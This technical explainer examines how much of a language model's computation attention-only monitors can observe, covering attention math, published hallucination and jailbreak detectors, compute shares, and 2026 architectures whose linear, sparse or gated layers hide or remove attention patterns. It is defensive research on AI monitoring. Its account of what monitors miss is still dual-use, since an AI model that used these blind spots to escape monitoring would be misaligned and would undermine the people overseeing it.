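# How much of a language model's computation can be seen from its attention patterns alone

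## What an attention-only monitor reads

A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes for each position how probable every possible next token is. Most such models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers transform the information at each token separately. Attention layers also produce tables of weights, called attention patterns, that record how strongly each token draws on each earlier token.

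Developers want to monitor models as they run, to catch invented answers, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce content its developer tried to prevent) and other faults. Some monitors take only attention patterns as input. These patterns are appealing because they have the same format in every model that produces them, and a person can partly interpret them. For example, a weight of 0.6 on a word means that the head took 60% of its mixture from that word. But the patterns record only part of what the model computes, and the size of that part depends a good deal on what one measures.

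### The parts of a transformer

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is useful for this question because its description separates parts of the transformer that efficient code combines.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer reads these vectors and adds its result to the one at each position. Elhage and colleagues call the running vector at a position the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. In large models it can have tens of thousands of entries. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

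An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, produces its own attention pattern, and adds its own output to the residual stream. In this design, only the heads move information between token positions. An MLP layer produces no attention pattern. It takes the vector at a single position, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (one "neuron" each), multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result back to the residual stream.

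### One head in symbols

Write $x_i$ for the residual-stream vector at token $i$ as it enters the layer. A head has four matrices of learned numbers: query ($W_Q$), key ($W_K$), value ($W_V$) and output ($W_O$). It first gives every pair of tokens a score,

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. It then turns the scores for token $i$ into weights with a softmax, a function that makes every number positive and scales the row to sum to 1:

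$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

The sum runs only over token $i$ itself and the tokens before it, because the model may not look ahead. Finally the head adds this to the residual stream at token $i$:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,(x_j W_V W_O).$$

Real models also normalise the vectors first. Many encode word order in the queries and keys, and many share keys and values within groups of heads. None of this changes the form of the equations.

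The query-key (QK) computation is everything that goes into $a_{ij}$, and it determines where the head attends. The output-value (OV) computation is the factor $x_j W_V W_O$, which determines what the head carries over from token $j$ once it attends there. Elhage and colleagues call the choice of source tokens "completely separable" from what the head reads there and how it writes it. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ are not in the formula for that head's attention weights.

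| Symbol | What it is | Does an attention-only monitor see it? |
|---|---|---|
| $a_{ij}$ | attention weight of token $i$ on token $j$ | yes |
| $s_{ij}$ | score before the softmax | only differences within a row, which the weights imply |
| $x_i$, $x_j$ | residual-stream vectors | no |
| $x_i W_Q$, $x_j W_K$ | queries and keys | no |
| $x_j W_V$ | value vector, the content on offer at token $j$ | no |
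| $x_j W_V W_O$ | that content as the head writes it | no |
| $\text{output}_i$ | what the head adds to the residual stream | no |
| MLP neurons and outputs | everything an MLP layer computes | no |

Attention patterns are the only visible row of the eight, but they make up a large amount of data. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) treats the full set of patterns as a four-dimensional array (tokens by tokens by layers by heads). Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 heads in each of 36 layers, so every text yields 1,152 patterns. The memory they need grows with the square of the text's length. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about a gigabyte for one 32-head layer at 4,000 tokens.

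Production systems do not store attention patterns. FlashAttention, the standard fast method for computing attention, works through the scores in small tiles and discards the weights as it goes, so a monitor has to extract what it needs during the computation. Volodichev and colleagues wrote code that extracts the statistics used by five published detectors this way. On Qwen3-8B it added 16% to the running time at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000.

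A bigger restriction is that many layers in newer designs have no attention patterns. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, released the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention. These layers compress the text so far into a fixed-size state (*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, 2026) instead of keeping separate keys and values for each token. They therefore produce no softmax weights over tokens for an attention-only monitor to read. The remaining 24 layers do have patterns, though each token attends to at most 2,048 selected positions. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar mix, with ordinary softmax attention in 12 of 48 layers.

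The residual stream is changing too. Kimi K3 uses Attention Residuals, which make a layer's input a weighted sum of earlier outputs instead of a plain sum. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula, in which the weights come from a softmax over earlier layers. These weights run across layers rather than tokens, so they are not attention patterns in the sense used here. Most research on attention-only monitoring concerns the older kind of model, with a softmax attention pattern in every layer.

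### One sentence through one head and one MLP layer

Take the text "The capital of Peru is" and suppose, for simplicity, that each word is one token. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose that at the token "is", a head computes scores of 0 for "The", 2 for "capital", 0 for "of", 3 for "Peru" and 1 for "is" itself. The softmax turns these five scores into the weights 0.031, 0.230, 0.031, 0.624 and 0.084, which sum to 1 and form one row of the head's pattern.

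Suppose two entries of the residual stream matter here, one for "the topic is Peru" and the other for "a capital city should come next". Both are zero at "is" before the head acts. The value and output matrices turn the vector at "Peru" into 4 units of the Peru entry, the vector at "capital" into 4 units of the capital entry, and the other three vectors into zero. The head multiplies these outputs by the attention weights and sums them, which adds 0.624 × 4 ≈ 2.50 units of Peru and 0.230 × 4 = 0.92 units of capital to the residual stream at "is".

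Next, a neuron in the MLP layer adds the two entries, subtracts 3, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Here it outputs about 0.42. It would output zero with the Peru entry alone or the capital entry alone, so it detects the combination. The layer's second matrix uses the 0.42 to make "Lima" more likely as the next token.

An attention-only monitor receives the five weights. A reader who also had the words could guess that the model was combining "Peru" with "capital". But the weights show neither what the neuron tests for nor the answer, Lima. If training had wired the same neuron to "Cusco", the weights would be the same and the answer would be wrong.

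The model also computes its attention pattern before it picks the next token. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) points out that all candidate next tokens share one pattern at a given step. The chosen token can affect attention only from the following step on.

### Monitors that read attention, and monitors that only sound as if they do

Chuang and colleagues built the best-known attention-only monitor, which looks for answers that the supplied document does not support. At each step, for each head, it computes the average attention weight on the document's tokens and the average on the tokens generated so far, then divides the first by the sum of the two. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so this gives 1,024 ratios. The monitor averages each ratio over a stretch of text and feeds the results to a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up its inputs with learned weights.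 It doesn't use the tokens themselves, but someone has to mark where the document ends, which is a small piece of information from outside the attention patterns.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues built a monitor that combines attention weights with the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. Those probabilities depend on the whole network, including the MLP layers, so only the version they tested without the probabilities counts as attention-only.

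A residual-stream probe instead reads the vectors $x_i$ (often called hidden states or activations), usually at one layer. The simplest kind computes $w \cdot x_i$ at every token, where $w$ is a learned vector, and averages the results. Given all the residual-stream vectors entering a layer and the model's weights, one can compute that layer's attention weights $a_{ij}$ exactly, but one can't in general recover the vectors from the attention weights. A small probe doesn't compute the attention weights, though, so it may miss something that is plain in the pattern. Experiments are needed to determine which input works better for a given fault.

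The attention-pooling probe causes confusion, since papers usually shorten its name to "attention probe". Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give a clear example. They wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts that users send to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their attention probe takes the residual-stream vectors from a middle layer, passes each through a small MLP of its own to get $y_j$, and computes

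$$\sum_{h} \frac{\sum_j e^{q_h \cdot y_j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q_h \cdot y_j}}.$$

The probe is in a sense an attention head, but it learned its own query vectors $q_h$ and value vectors $v_h$ from labelled prompts. Its softmax weights reflect which tokens are useful for spotting an attack, and they need not resemble any attention weight $a_{ij}$ inside Gemini. The probe never receives Gemini's attention weights, so its success is evidence about the residual stream.

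Two other papers with "attention probing" in their titles also probe hidden states rather than attention patterns. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) uses a learned weighting of hidden states. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) applies a learned attention across the layers of the residual stream. It also compares this method with a probe on the activations of attention heads. That probe is closer to an attention-only monitor but still isn't one, because the activations are weighted sums of value vectors and so mix the attention pattern with the content.

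### AUROC

Most of these papers score a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive case (say, an invented answer) a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case (a sound one), counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

Suppose three invented answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four sound answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each invented answer with each sound one gives twelve pairs. The invented answer scores higher in ten of them, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. Many papers multiply this by 100 and print 83.

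AUROC needs no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but less informative about how well they work in use. Volodichev and colleagues report F1 in their main results because a deployed detector has to label each answer one way or the other. AUROC is an even poorer guide to practical use when faults are rare. If 100 of 100,000 outputs are bad, a detector that catches 90% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones will catch 90 bad outputs and raise 4,995 false alarms.

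A classifier can also reach a high AUROC without any access to the model's internals. Volodichev and colleagues found that a classifier given only the words of the answer, without the document, reached 0.84 on one hallucination benchmark before they filtered it. An attention-only monitor with the same score on that data would have shown very little about what attention patterns reveal.

### Three meanings of "how much"

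"How much of the computation can an attention-only monitor observe?" runs together three questions with different units and, often, different answers.

Some fraction of the multiplications and additions needed to run a language model goes into computing the attention weights $a_{ij}$, and the rest goes into value vectors, outputs and MLP layers. This fraction depends on the model's dimensions and the length of the text, not on what the text is about.

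Another question is how much of the model's behaviour depends on its attention pattern. To answer it, an experimenter has to alter some attention weights, or hold them fixed, and watch the output. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, did this with models that had two layers of one head each and had learned to close nested brackets correctly. When they blocked attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 0.967, compared with 0.014 when they blocked a random link. This behaviour depends almost entirely on one entry per row of the attention pattern, however little arithmetic went into computing it. The task favours that result, since it consists of finding a single matching token.

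The remaining question is how many of the faults detectable from a model's internals can be detected from attention alone, and how reliably. This is a question about correlation rather than causation, and the information a probe can read from a model may differ from the information that affects its answers. In the bracket models, a probe could read the depth of nesting from the residual stream, yet removing the directions it used barely affected the answers, although Sharma and colleagues add that those directions do help to compute the attention pattern. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. Probes could read the count from some tokens that no longer influenced the answer, but found little in other tokens that changed the answer when the experimenters swapped them.

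In an extreme case from Volodichev and colleagues, attention helps detect unsupported answers that it played no part in producing. Their detectors read the internals of a small model, including its attention, as it rereads an answer that a different model wrote.

All three questions can be answered for an invented case in which a bank uses a language model to decide on loan applications that share the same layout. Computing the attention patterns takes 5% of the model's arithmetic. The heads always fetch the applicant's income and the size of the loan from the same two lines, and an MLP layer compares the two figures. When engineers hold every pattern fixed at its average over many applications, 1 decision in 100 changes, so the causal share for this behaviour is about 1%. But after the MLP layer computes a refusal, a head in a later layer attends to the paragraph of bank rules to fetch wording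 for the letter. A monitor that reads only that head's attention weights, before the model has written a word, separates refusals from approvals with an AUROC of 0.97.

The monitor would have seemed hopeless from the 5% or the 1% alone. But someone who saw only the 0.97 might conclude that the model makes its decision by attention, and expect the monitor to reveal an unfair comparison of the figures, which it cannot do. The 0.97 also depends on the rules being in the prompt. If the bank moved them elsewhere, the head would have nothing to fetch and the monitor might do no better than guessing, even though the model would still refuse the same applicants.

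## The share of a model's arithmetic that produces the pattern

In an ordinary transformer, the query-key computation takes about a tenth of the arithmetic on a short text and more than two fifths on a very long one. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because every layer has a softmax attention pattern and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta's Llama Team, 2024) gives the dimensions. The model has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 MLP neurons, and its residual-stream vectors have 4,096 entries. A head's query, key and value vectors each have 4,096 / 32 = 128 entries. To save memory, each group of four heads shares one set of keys and values, so a layer has 8 sets instead of 32.

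### Counting the parameters

Multiplying a vector by a matrix takes one multiplication for each number in the matrix. A layer therefore does one multiplication per token for each of its parameters (learned numbers), leaving aside the comparisons between tokens.

| Part of one layer | Matrices | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | 4,096 × 4,096 and 4,096 × 1,024 | 21.0 million | 9.6% |
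| Values and outputs | 4,096 × 1,024 and 4,096 × 4,096 | 21.0 million | 9.6% |
| MLP | three of 4,096 × 14,336 | 176.2 million | 80.8% |

Llama's MLP has three matrices because it uses a variant called SwiGLU, in which an extra matrix computes a multiplier for each neuron. After the last layer, the model also scores the 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, which takes another 524 million multiplications. With this scoring step included, the query-key share of the whole model is 8.9%. The figures below exclude the scoring step.

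### Adding the comparisons between tokens

To produce one row of its pattern, a head compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far. Each comparison takes 128 multiplications, so with $n$ tokens the 32 heads of a layer need $4096n$. Mixing the value vectors in the resulting proportions takes another $4096n$, which belongs to the output-value side. For the token at position $n$, the share of the arithmetic that goes into the pattern is then

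$$\frac{21.0\text{ million} + 4096\,n}{218.1\text{ million} + 8192\,n}.$$

The Llama Team trained its models first on texts of about 8,000 tokens and then on texts of up to 131,072 tokens. The same calculation gives lower shares for the two larger models in the family at both lengths.

| Model | Very short text | Token 8,192 | Token 131,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.6% | 19% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.8% | 14% | 38% |
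| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9% | 12% | 33% |

The larger models have lower shares on long texts because their matrices grow roughly with the square of the vector length, while the arithmetic for comparisons grows only in proportion to it. The share can't reach 50% in any model of this design, since every comparison comes with a step of mixing values that takes as much arithmetic. The table covers only the last token of each text. Earlier tokens are compared with fewer tokens, so the average over the whole text is lower. For the smallest model, it is 15% at 8,192 tokens and 38% at 131,072.

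### Many numbers from little arithmetic

At the token in position $n$, a layer of Llama-3.1-8B produces $32n$ new attention weights. The residual-stream vector entering that layer has 4,096 entries. Past token 128, an attention-only monitor therefore reads more numbers per layer than the vector contains. It reads 64 times as many at token 8,192 and 1,024 times as many at token 131,072, which is more than 4 million weights for a single token in a single layer.

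Those numbers depend heavily on one another, though. A head computes its row from the keys of the tokens so far and one query, which has 128 entries however long the text is. Once the keys are fixed, the 4 million weights depend only on 4,096 query entries.

The same algebra also runs backwards. The softmax makes the logarithm of the ratio of two weights a simple function of the query:

$$\log\frac{a_{ij}}{a_{ik}} = \frac{q_i\cdot(k_j-k_k)}{\sqrt{128}},$$

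where $q_i$ is the query at token $i$ and $k_j$ and $k_k$ are two keys. With 129 tokens there are 128 such equations, normally enough to solve for the query. Someone who knew the keys and the query matrices could then work back from the queries of all 32 heads to the residual-stream vector, apart from its overall length, which the model normalises away. With perfect precision, one layer's attention weights at one token could therefore carry nearly as much information as the vector they came from. But an attention-only monitor has no keys. If a model doubled every query and halved every key, the pattern would stay the same, and so the weights alone can't settle what the queries were. Rounding would spoil the calculation in practice anyway, especially for tokens with weights close to zero.

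A 10% share of the arithmetic does not mean that the pattern holds 10% of the information. The vectors that enter layer 20 include the outputs of 19 earlier MLP layers, any of which may affect where the heads in layer 20 attend. A large share would not guarantee an informative pattern either. A head that always attended to the previous token would take as many multiplications as any other, but its pattern would be the same for every text.

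The order of computation limits what can be seen from attention patterns. After a model has computed its final attention pattern, it still has to apply the last layer's value vectors, output matrices and MLP, and then score the vocabulary. On a short text, these steps make up about 10% of Llama-3.1-8B's arithmetic, and they can affect attention only through the token the model chooses next.

### Recovering a pattern that the model never stores

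Llama-3.1-8B's full attention patterns for an 8,192-token text would take up 137 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, including the half of each pattern that is always zero. The model's parameters take up about 16 gigabytes. At 131,072 tokens, the patterns would take up 35 terabytes. FlashAttention avoids storing the patterns by discarding the attention weights, so a monitor needs extra computation to recover them.

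One way to get the pattern is to recompute the weights. While a model writes, the server keeps the keys of all earlier tokens because it needs them to process the next token. Multiplying the new query by those keys gives the new row of the pattern. Doing this for every head would add 12% to the arithmetic at token 8,192 and 42% at token 131,072. However, the server usually discards the prompt's queries, so a monitor that needs the prompt's rows has to collect them while the model reads the prompt.

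Calculating a summary during the first pass takes less compute. FlashAttention already keeps a running total of $e^{s_{ij}}$ for each row, since the softmax divides by it. To measure how much weight falls on a supplied document, a monitor can keep a second total for the document's tokens only and divide it by the first at the end. The extra storage is one number per head and row. The entropy of a row, a measure of how evenly a head spreads its attention, needs one more total, of $s_{ij}e^{s_{ij}}$. The code by Volodichev and colleagues works this way. But the developer has to choose the statistics in advance. To examine a different feature of the pattern after an incident, someone would have to run the text through the model again.

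### Layers that have no pattern to recover

Linear attention saves the cost of comparing every pair of tokens by removing the softmax. The weight on token $j$ is then simply $q_i\cdot k_j$, and the sum can be regrouped:

$$\sum_{j\le i}(q_i\cdot k_j)\,v_j \;=\; q_i\Big(\sum_{j\le i}k_j^{\top}v_j\Big).$$

The bracket on the right is a matrix of fixed size. The model updates it at each token and can then discard that token's key and value. In Kimi K3, the July 2026 Moonshot model that preceded K3.1 Pro, this matrix is 128 × 128 for each head of the linear layers. Such a head does the same amount of work at token ten as at token one million, as codepointer points out in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. State-space layers such as Mamba-2, which NVIDIA uses in its Nemotron models, also keep information about earlier tokens in a state of fixed size.

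One could still store all the keys and calculate $q_i\cdot k_j$ afterwards as a rough pattern. These numbers can be negative and don't sum to 1, so "60% of the mixture came from this word" no longer has a clear meaning. Kimi Delta Attention, which Kimi K3 uses, also fades and overwrites old content, so the effective weight on an early word depends on every token since. Storing the keys would also give up the memory saving that the design is meant to provide.

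Most large models with linear layers keep some softmax layers. Purely linear models lose some of the ability to find and match a particular earlier token, according to *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026). A common mix is three linear layers to one softmax layer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the Kimi team's comparison of different mixes by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among (lower is better). The three-to-one mix scored 5.65, an even split 5.66, seven to one 5.70 and pure softmax attention 5.77. These differences are small, but they explain why developers see little reason to use more softmax layers.

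The same work gives a rough idea of how much a hybrid depends on each kind of layer. Removing the linear layers raised perplexity more than 35,000-fold, while removing the softmax layers raised it about 82-fold. The comparison is uneven because a three-to-one mix has three times as many linear layers to remove, and a model whose perplexity has risen 82-fold is also useless. Still, the results are evidence that the linear layers also do essential work and don't just save money. *What Broke & Why* attributes precise long-distance copying to the softmax layers. If that is right, a monitor that checks whether an answer draws on a document should lose less information in a hybrid than one that looks for something unrelated to retrieval.

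If 24 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers used linear attention of about the same size instead of softmax attention, the share of arithmetic that goes into softmax patterns would also fall, from 19% to about 6% at token 8,192 and from 43% to about 29% at token 131,072.

Kimi K3's softmax layers are every fourth layer from 4 to 92, plus the last layer, 93, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. Up to layer 92, a monitor could therefore read the attention pattern in only one of every four layers.

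### Patterns with most of the entries missing

Other designs keep the softmax but restrict which tokens it covers. With a sliding window, a head can attend only to the most recent tokens, often 128 to 2,048 of them. Developers usually mix sliding-window layers with a smaller number of global layers that cover the whole text.

This would affect the monitor that Chuang and colleagues built, which compares attention on a document with attention on the answer so far. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 60 layers with a 128-token attention window and 10 layers with global attention. Once the answer is longer than 128 tokens, the 60 windowed layers can no longer attend to the document. Their ratios are then zero whether the answer is sound or invented, so the monitor can use only the 10 global layers.

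DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which several companies now use, chooses which tokens to attend to by their content. A small extra component, the indexer, has its own queries and keys. According to *GLM-5*, a set of Oakland University lecture slides, the indexer's heads score every earlier token, and the indexer adds up their scores with learned weights and keeps the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. The main heads then compute an ordinary softmax over those tokens. On a text shorter than 2,048 tokens, the indexer selects every earlier token, so the attention is unchanged. At token 131,072, it leaves out 98.4% of the text so far.

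The indexer moves part of the decision about where to attend out of the attention pattern. In Kimi K3.1 Pro it has 32 heads of 128 dimensions, so scoring one earlier token takes 4,096 multiplications, as many as all the heads in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B need to do the same. The pattern shows which tokens the indexer picked but not their scores, so a token with zero weight may have narrowly missed selection or been irrelevant. Some models also reuse a selection to save computation. In Z.ai's GLM-5.2, three further layers use the tokens that one layer's indexer selected. Their heads can weight those tokens differently but can't attend to any others.

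DeepSeek's V4 models go further and compress earlier tokens into fewer entries before attending to them. A weight on one of these entries covers several tokens, so a reader can't tell which of them mattered.

### Gates that act after the pattern

Many recent models multiply a head's mixture by a gate before adding it to the residual stream. In the notation used earlier, the output becomes

$$\text{output}_i = \Big(g_i \odot \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_jW_V\Big)W_O, \qquad g_i = \sigma(x_iW_G),$$

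where $W_G$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Some models use one gate value for a whole head and others a separate value for each entry. Either way, the gate isn't in the formula for the weights $a_{ij}$.

In the example of "The capital of Peru is", the head put a weight of 0.624 on "Peru" and 0.230 on "capital", which added 2.50 and 0.92 units to the residual stream. If the head had a gate that multiplied its output by 0.1, the attention weights would be the same, but the head would add only 0.25 and 0.09 units. The neuron that activates only when the total is above 3 would stay at zero and would not contribute to predicting "Lima". In a model without gates, a head with little to contribute often puts most of its weight on the first token instead (an attention sink), which is visible in the pattern.

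Recording the gates would add little data, only one number per head or one per entry, but a monitor that used them would no longer rely on attention patterns alone.

### What the leading open models of 2026 use

Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists the mix of layers in each model. The table counts only layers that move information between tokens. A "full" pattern covers the whole text, however long, and "none listed" means Raschka's entry mentions no attention gate.

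| Model (2026) | No softmax pattern | Restricted pattern | Full pattern | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November) | 69 linear | 24 sparse | 0 | yes |
| Tencent Hy4 770B (November) | 0 | 78 sparse | 0 | yes |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (September) | 0 | 38 compressed, 2 windowed | 0 | none listed |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (August) | 34 linear | 11 sparse | 0 | none listed |
| Mistral Large 4 (October) | 0 | 72 sparse | 0 | none listed |
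| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 0 | 40 windowed | 8 | yes |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (September) | 0 | 60 windowed | 10 | none listed |
| Muse Spark Open (October) | 0 | 46 windowed | 16 | yes |
| Ling 3.1 Flash (October) | 63 linear | 0 | 9 | yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B (August) | 48 linear | 0 | 16 | yes |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (June) | 48 state-space | 0 | 12 | none listed |
| Granite 4.1 30B (April) | 0 | 0 | 64 | none listed |

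Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent Hy4 first among open models with more than 150 billion parameters, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On a long text, no layer in any of the three has a full attention pattern. The older design with full attention is now used mainly in smaller models such as IBM's Granite 4.1.

The change is less complete across a wider range of models. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts 138 entries in the gallery, some of them several years old. Of these, 32 use linear or other recurrent layers, 46 mix local and global attention, and 19 use some form of sparse selection. Some models belong to more than one group. One model, xLSTM 7B, has no attention.

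Developers of the strongest closed models mostly don't publish such details, so it is hard to know how far the table applies to them, but the best open models are not far behind in ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on December 3.

A small share of a model's layers can still produce many attention patterns. Kimi K3 has 96 attention heads per layer, according to its Hugging Face model card, *Kimi K3*, so its 24 softmax layers produce 2,304 patterns for every text. That is more than twice the 1,024 that Chuang and colleagues got from all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B.

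## Why the same pattern can go with different outputs

An attention pattern gives the proportions in which a head mixes information from earlier tokens, but not the information it mixes. The argument for this needs only the equations for a single head:

1. The head's output at token $i$ is $\sum_j a_{ij}\tilde v_j$, where $\tilde v_j = x_jW_VW_O$ is the value vector of token $j$ as the head writes it to the residual stream.
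2. The weights $a_{ij}$ depend only on queries and keys.
3. The vectors $\tilde v_j$ can change while every query and key stays the same.
4. So the same weights can go with different outputs.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. One reason to accept that step is that further training could change $W_V$ or $W_O$ alone, which can change a head's output without changing its pattern. A change in the text can have the same effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, a head's query and key matrices each read 128 of the 4,096 directions in a residual-stream vector, so at least 3,840 directions affect neither the queries nor the keys. Normalisation aside, a change along one of these directions can alter the head's value vectors without altering its pattern. Other heads in the layer read other directions, so a monitor with all their patterns is more likely to detect such a change than a monitor with only one.

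The argument proves that outputs can differ under the same pattern, but it doesn't prove that they often do. In a trained model, patterns and values come from the same residual-stream vectors, and a monitor can learn regularities that connect them. Measurement is needed to find out how much uncertainty about the output remains in practice once the attention pattern is known.

### An example with two tokens

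Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on one token and 0.1 on another. The first token's value vector has length 1 and the second's has length 20. Their contributions have lengths 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × 20 = 2.0, so the second token contributes more than twice as much as the first, with a ninth of the weight.

Even with the weights fixed at 0.9 and 0.1, the output also depends on the directions of the two vectors. If they point the same way, the output has length 2.9. If the second vector is reversed, the output becomes 0.9 − 2.0 = −1.1, which is shorter and points the other way. If the vectors are at right angles, the output has length 2.2.

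### How much values vary in trained models

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) measured the lengths (norms) of the vectors $\tilde v_j$ in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT is an early Google model that fills in missing words and lets every token attend in both directions. Within a head, the standard deviation of the length was on average 22% of the mean. In the most variable head, lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

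The 22% spread was systematic, which makes it more than a minor problem. BERT's input contains separator tokens that mark where a passage ends, and these receive a lot of attention. The rank correlation between a separator's attention weight and the length of its value vector was −0.69, so the heavy weights mostly fell on short vectors and the two cancelled out. For ordinary tokens the correlation was −0.06, so weight and length were almost unrelated.

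BERT also discounted common words by giving them shorter value vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its value vector but only 0.06 with its attention weight. When Kobayashi and colleagues left out special tokens, full stops and commas, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. Someone who had only the attention pattern would miss most of this discounting.

Value lengths help show what a model is doing. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer to translate German into English, then used its attention to match the German words with the English ones. With attention weights alone, the error rate in the best layer was 29.8%. Multiplying the weights by the value lengths reduced it to 25.0%, compared with 28.4% for a standard word-alignment program. The improvement was moderate, and in that layer most of the matches could already be found from the weights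 alone.

Lengths leave out direction, which Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, added. They define a token's contribution as

$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\,\frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j),$$

where $o_i$ is the output and the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The contributions sum to 1, but single ones can be negative. In the two-token example, they are 0.31 and 0.69 when the vectors agree, and −0.82 and 1.82 when they are opposed.

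Cunningham and Cirone then checked how well each factor predicts the contributions in Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary web text. The attention weight alone explained 5.5% of the variance. Most of that failure came from the first token, which gets heavy weight and contributes little. The results for all other tokens were much better:

| Predictor (first token excluded) | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Attention weight | 44.9% |
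| Attention weight × length | 57.9% |
| Attention weight × direction | 83.4% |

An attention-only monitor that ignores the first token captures a bit less than half of the variation in what tokens contribute, and direction accounts for more of the rest than length does. Each contribution was measured against the output of the whole layer, so part of the uncaptured variation comes from differences between heads rather than between tokens.

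An experimenter can also change the values directly without changing the pattern. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced Value Zeroing, which replaces one token's value vector with zeros in every head of a layer, leaves all queries and keys unchanged, and measures how much the layer's output changes. Each test sentence had a blank and one cue word that determined the correct way to fill it. For example, in "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", BERT must choose between "do" and "does", and the cue is "pictures". BERT chose correctly in 96% of cases, so it must have been using the cue.

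Raw attention weights were worse than random scores at picking out the cue word. Weights multiplied by value lengths did much better, and Value Zeroing did best. Value Zeroing's scores also agreed better with the effect of deleting a word from the input, but the rank correlation was still low, at 0.26, compared with 0.19 for the length-weighted scores and −0.10 for raw attention. Part of the difficulty is that every method in the comparison has to combine scores from 12 layers into one.

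### Attention sinks

The most common case of heavy weight with little effect is the attention sink, a token that receives a large part of a head's attention but adds little to its output. It is usually the first token, often one that only marks the start of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of all attention goes to this marker.

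Sinks exist because softmax weights have to sum to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing. It can come close by attending to a token with a short value vector. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out that the head's output can't be longer than the weighted sum of the value vectors' lengths. If a head puts 0.95 of its attention on a sink whose value vector has length 0.1 and spreads the other 0.05 over vectors of length 1, its output has length at most 0.145, and the residual stream hardly changes.

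Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. In the example sentence, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker has the shortest, so the head makes a large change when it attends to the apostrophe and almost none when it attends to the marker. They argue that models need a way to limit these changes because repeated mixing would make the vectors of different tokens too alike.

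In models with ordinary softmax attention, the sink token's value vector is usually short. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that, across all the models tested, the first token's value vector had a median length between 0.05 and 0.30 times that of a typical vector in the same head. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's key is also short. The token still attracts attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

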